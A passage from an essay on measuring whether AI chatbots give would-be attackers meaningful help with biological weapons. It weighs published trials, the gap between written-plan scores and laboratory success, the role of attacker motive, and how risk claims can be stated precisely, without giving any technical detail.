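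Sceptics take similar steps. In their 2024 preprint, Peppin and colleagues wrote that the literature "does not support the notion" that chatbots can significantly increase the danger, which is a modest claim about what researchers have shown. Elsewhere they wrote that the evidence suggests chatbots do "not meaningfully increase the risk", which is a claim about the world. Walsh (2024) made a related complaint in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about that year's reassuring trials by RAND, which tested people's ability to write a plan, and OpenAI, which tested their access to information. Walsh thought both had perhaps overstated their results. OpenAI, for example, reported at most a mild uplift in "biological threat creation", although nobody in its trial had created anything.

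Evidence for a weak reading can also support a strong one, but usually only slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that a model triples success in the laboratory. They think the model has a 95% chance of raising scores on written plans if it does, and a 70% chance if it doesn't. On learning that the scores went up, this person should move from 20% to about 25%. A writer who raises the estimate further needs another reason, such as Amodei's argument that sceptics underestimate how fast the technology is improving. Readers can judge that argument separately from the test scores.

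### Does written advice convey hands-on skill?

Whether AI models can teach laboratory skills to a novice is a question of fact, whichever definitions are used. Romero-Severson and colleagues designed their pilot at Los Alamos on the view that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often stops an untrained person in biology. Brent and McKelvey think that models can put much of that skill into words. Hong and colleagues' results fall between these positions. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without it. But Hong and colleagues think the popularity of YouTube in both groups suggests that demonstration may teach clean technique better than text does.

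A trial with three groups could settle it, using harmless materials as before. All three groups would have the internet, one would also have a current model, and another would also have an experienced human teacher. The group with the teacher would show how much a beginner can gain from good coaching, which a trial with two groups can't measure. In an invented example, 20 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone, 60 with the teacher and 50 with the model. The teacher adds 40 points and the model adds 30, or three quarters as much. If the model added only 5 points, Brent and McKelvey would have a hard time defending their view, at least for that task and that model. The task would also need to be moderately difficult.

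### Do plan scores predict laboratory success?

Developers rely on written tests partly because they assume that people who write better plans would do better work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post, discusses the two big trials of February 2026 together and calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to study the subject empirically. Zhang and colleagues found a large gain on written and computer tasks, while Hong and colleagues found a small and uncertain one in the laboratory. Written tests probably exaggerate uplift, but comparing these trials can't show how closely written and laboratory results correlate, because the trials used different people and different tasks.

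To find out whether plan scores predict laboratory success, researchers would have to test the same people on both. Each participant would write a plan for a harmless laboratory task, independent experts would score it, and the participant would then try to carry it out. If people with high-scoring plans succeeded much more often than people with low-scoring ones, plan scores would be a reasonable substitute for expensive laboratory trials.

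The analysis should treat people with and without AI separately. Someone who writes a good plan unaided has shown some understanding of the work, but someone who copies one from a chatbot may have shown none, so the same score could predict success in one group and not in the other. Hong and colleagues found that, in the internet-only group, people who did better on a measure of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully. The estimate for the AI group was similar but not statistically significant. So at least one ability that researchers can measure outside the laboratory seems to matter inside it, though nonverbal reasoning is not the same as writing a plan.

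### How many people have both the motive and some skill?

Amodei's argument depends on who wants to carry out an attack as well as who can. He thinks ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers lacks the training and discipline. A powerful AI system would break that correlation by giving the loner the skill.

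The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could use a model to carry out a biological attack may not want to. An attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent individuals, and takes months of patience. David Manheim similarly told Transformer that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. Amodei replies that motives change, that ideological groups such as the 9/11 hijackers have been patient, and that one person or group with a rare motive would be enough. He would still bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible.

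People can accept all of this and still reach different conclusions because they assume different numbers. Suppose that 10 million people have enough scientific training to make a weapon with a model's help. If one in 10 million of them makes a serious attempt each year, the world should expect one attempt a year on average. If the figure is one in a billion, it should expect one every hundred years. Amodei's remark that the motive has to appear only once is true on either assumption, so a government can't use it to decide how urgently to act.

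No trial can measure this, but case files could narrow the range. Researchers could collect known plots to kill large numbers of people, including failed and abandoned ones, and record what training each plotter had, whether they considered biological weapons, and why they gave them up. If many had some scientific education and stopped because they lacked skill, that would support Amodei's view. If nearly all lost interest or preferred guns and bombs, the objection would look stronger. AI companies could add the requests they see from users who state a violent purpose, although careful plotters would hide theirs. Much of this evidence is confidential, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, so a team with security clearance would be best placed to count the cases and could publish totals without details.

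### Does asking for exact terms produce false precision?

One objection is that people who have to be exact will invent numbers. Measuring the wrong thing carefully can be worse than admitting ignorance, though Peppin and colleagues open their paper with Lord Kelvin's motto, "To measure is to know". A phrase such as "doubling or tripling" sounds like a laboratory result, and readers may give it more weight than "some help". Writers who fear being criticized for vagueness may prefer a poorly supported number to "we don't know".

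A claim can have an exact meaning without giving an exact effect size, and the objection confuses the two. Hong and colleagues define their participants, comparison and tasks precisely, but report that the effect on a typical task could be anything from a modest reduction to a gain of about 2.6 times. A claim can be just as clear with no number in it. An example is "Biology students do better with this model than with a search engine on written questions, by an amount we haven't measured, and we don't know whether this would help anyone cause harm." This claim either answers each of the four questions or states that the answer is unknown, and a critic knows what evidence would refute it.

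Chalmers' test doesn't require definitions. He points out that people can have a verbal dispute over whether a whale is a fish even if neither side could define "fish", and that they only need to restate part of their disagreement. Two experts who can't define "novice" can still agree to talk about people who have taken one university biology course.

The objection is stronger against organisations that have to turn a range into a decision. A company can report that a model's effect lies between 0.74 and 2.62, but it still has to decide whether to add the safeguards, and any cut-off inside that range will look more scientific than it is. The company can reduce the problem by publishing the range alongside the cut-off and explaining whether it would rather risk adding unnecessary safeguards or leaving out necessary ones.
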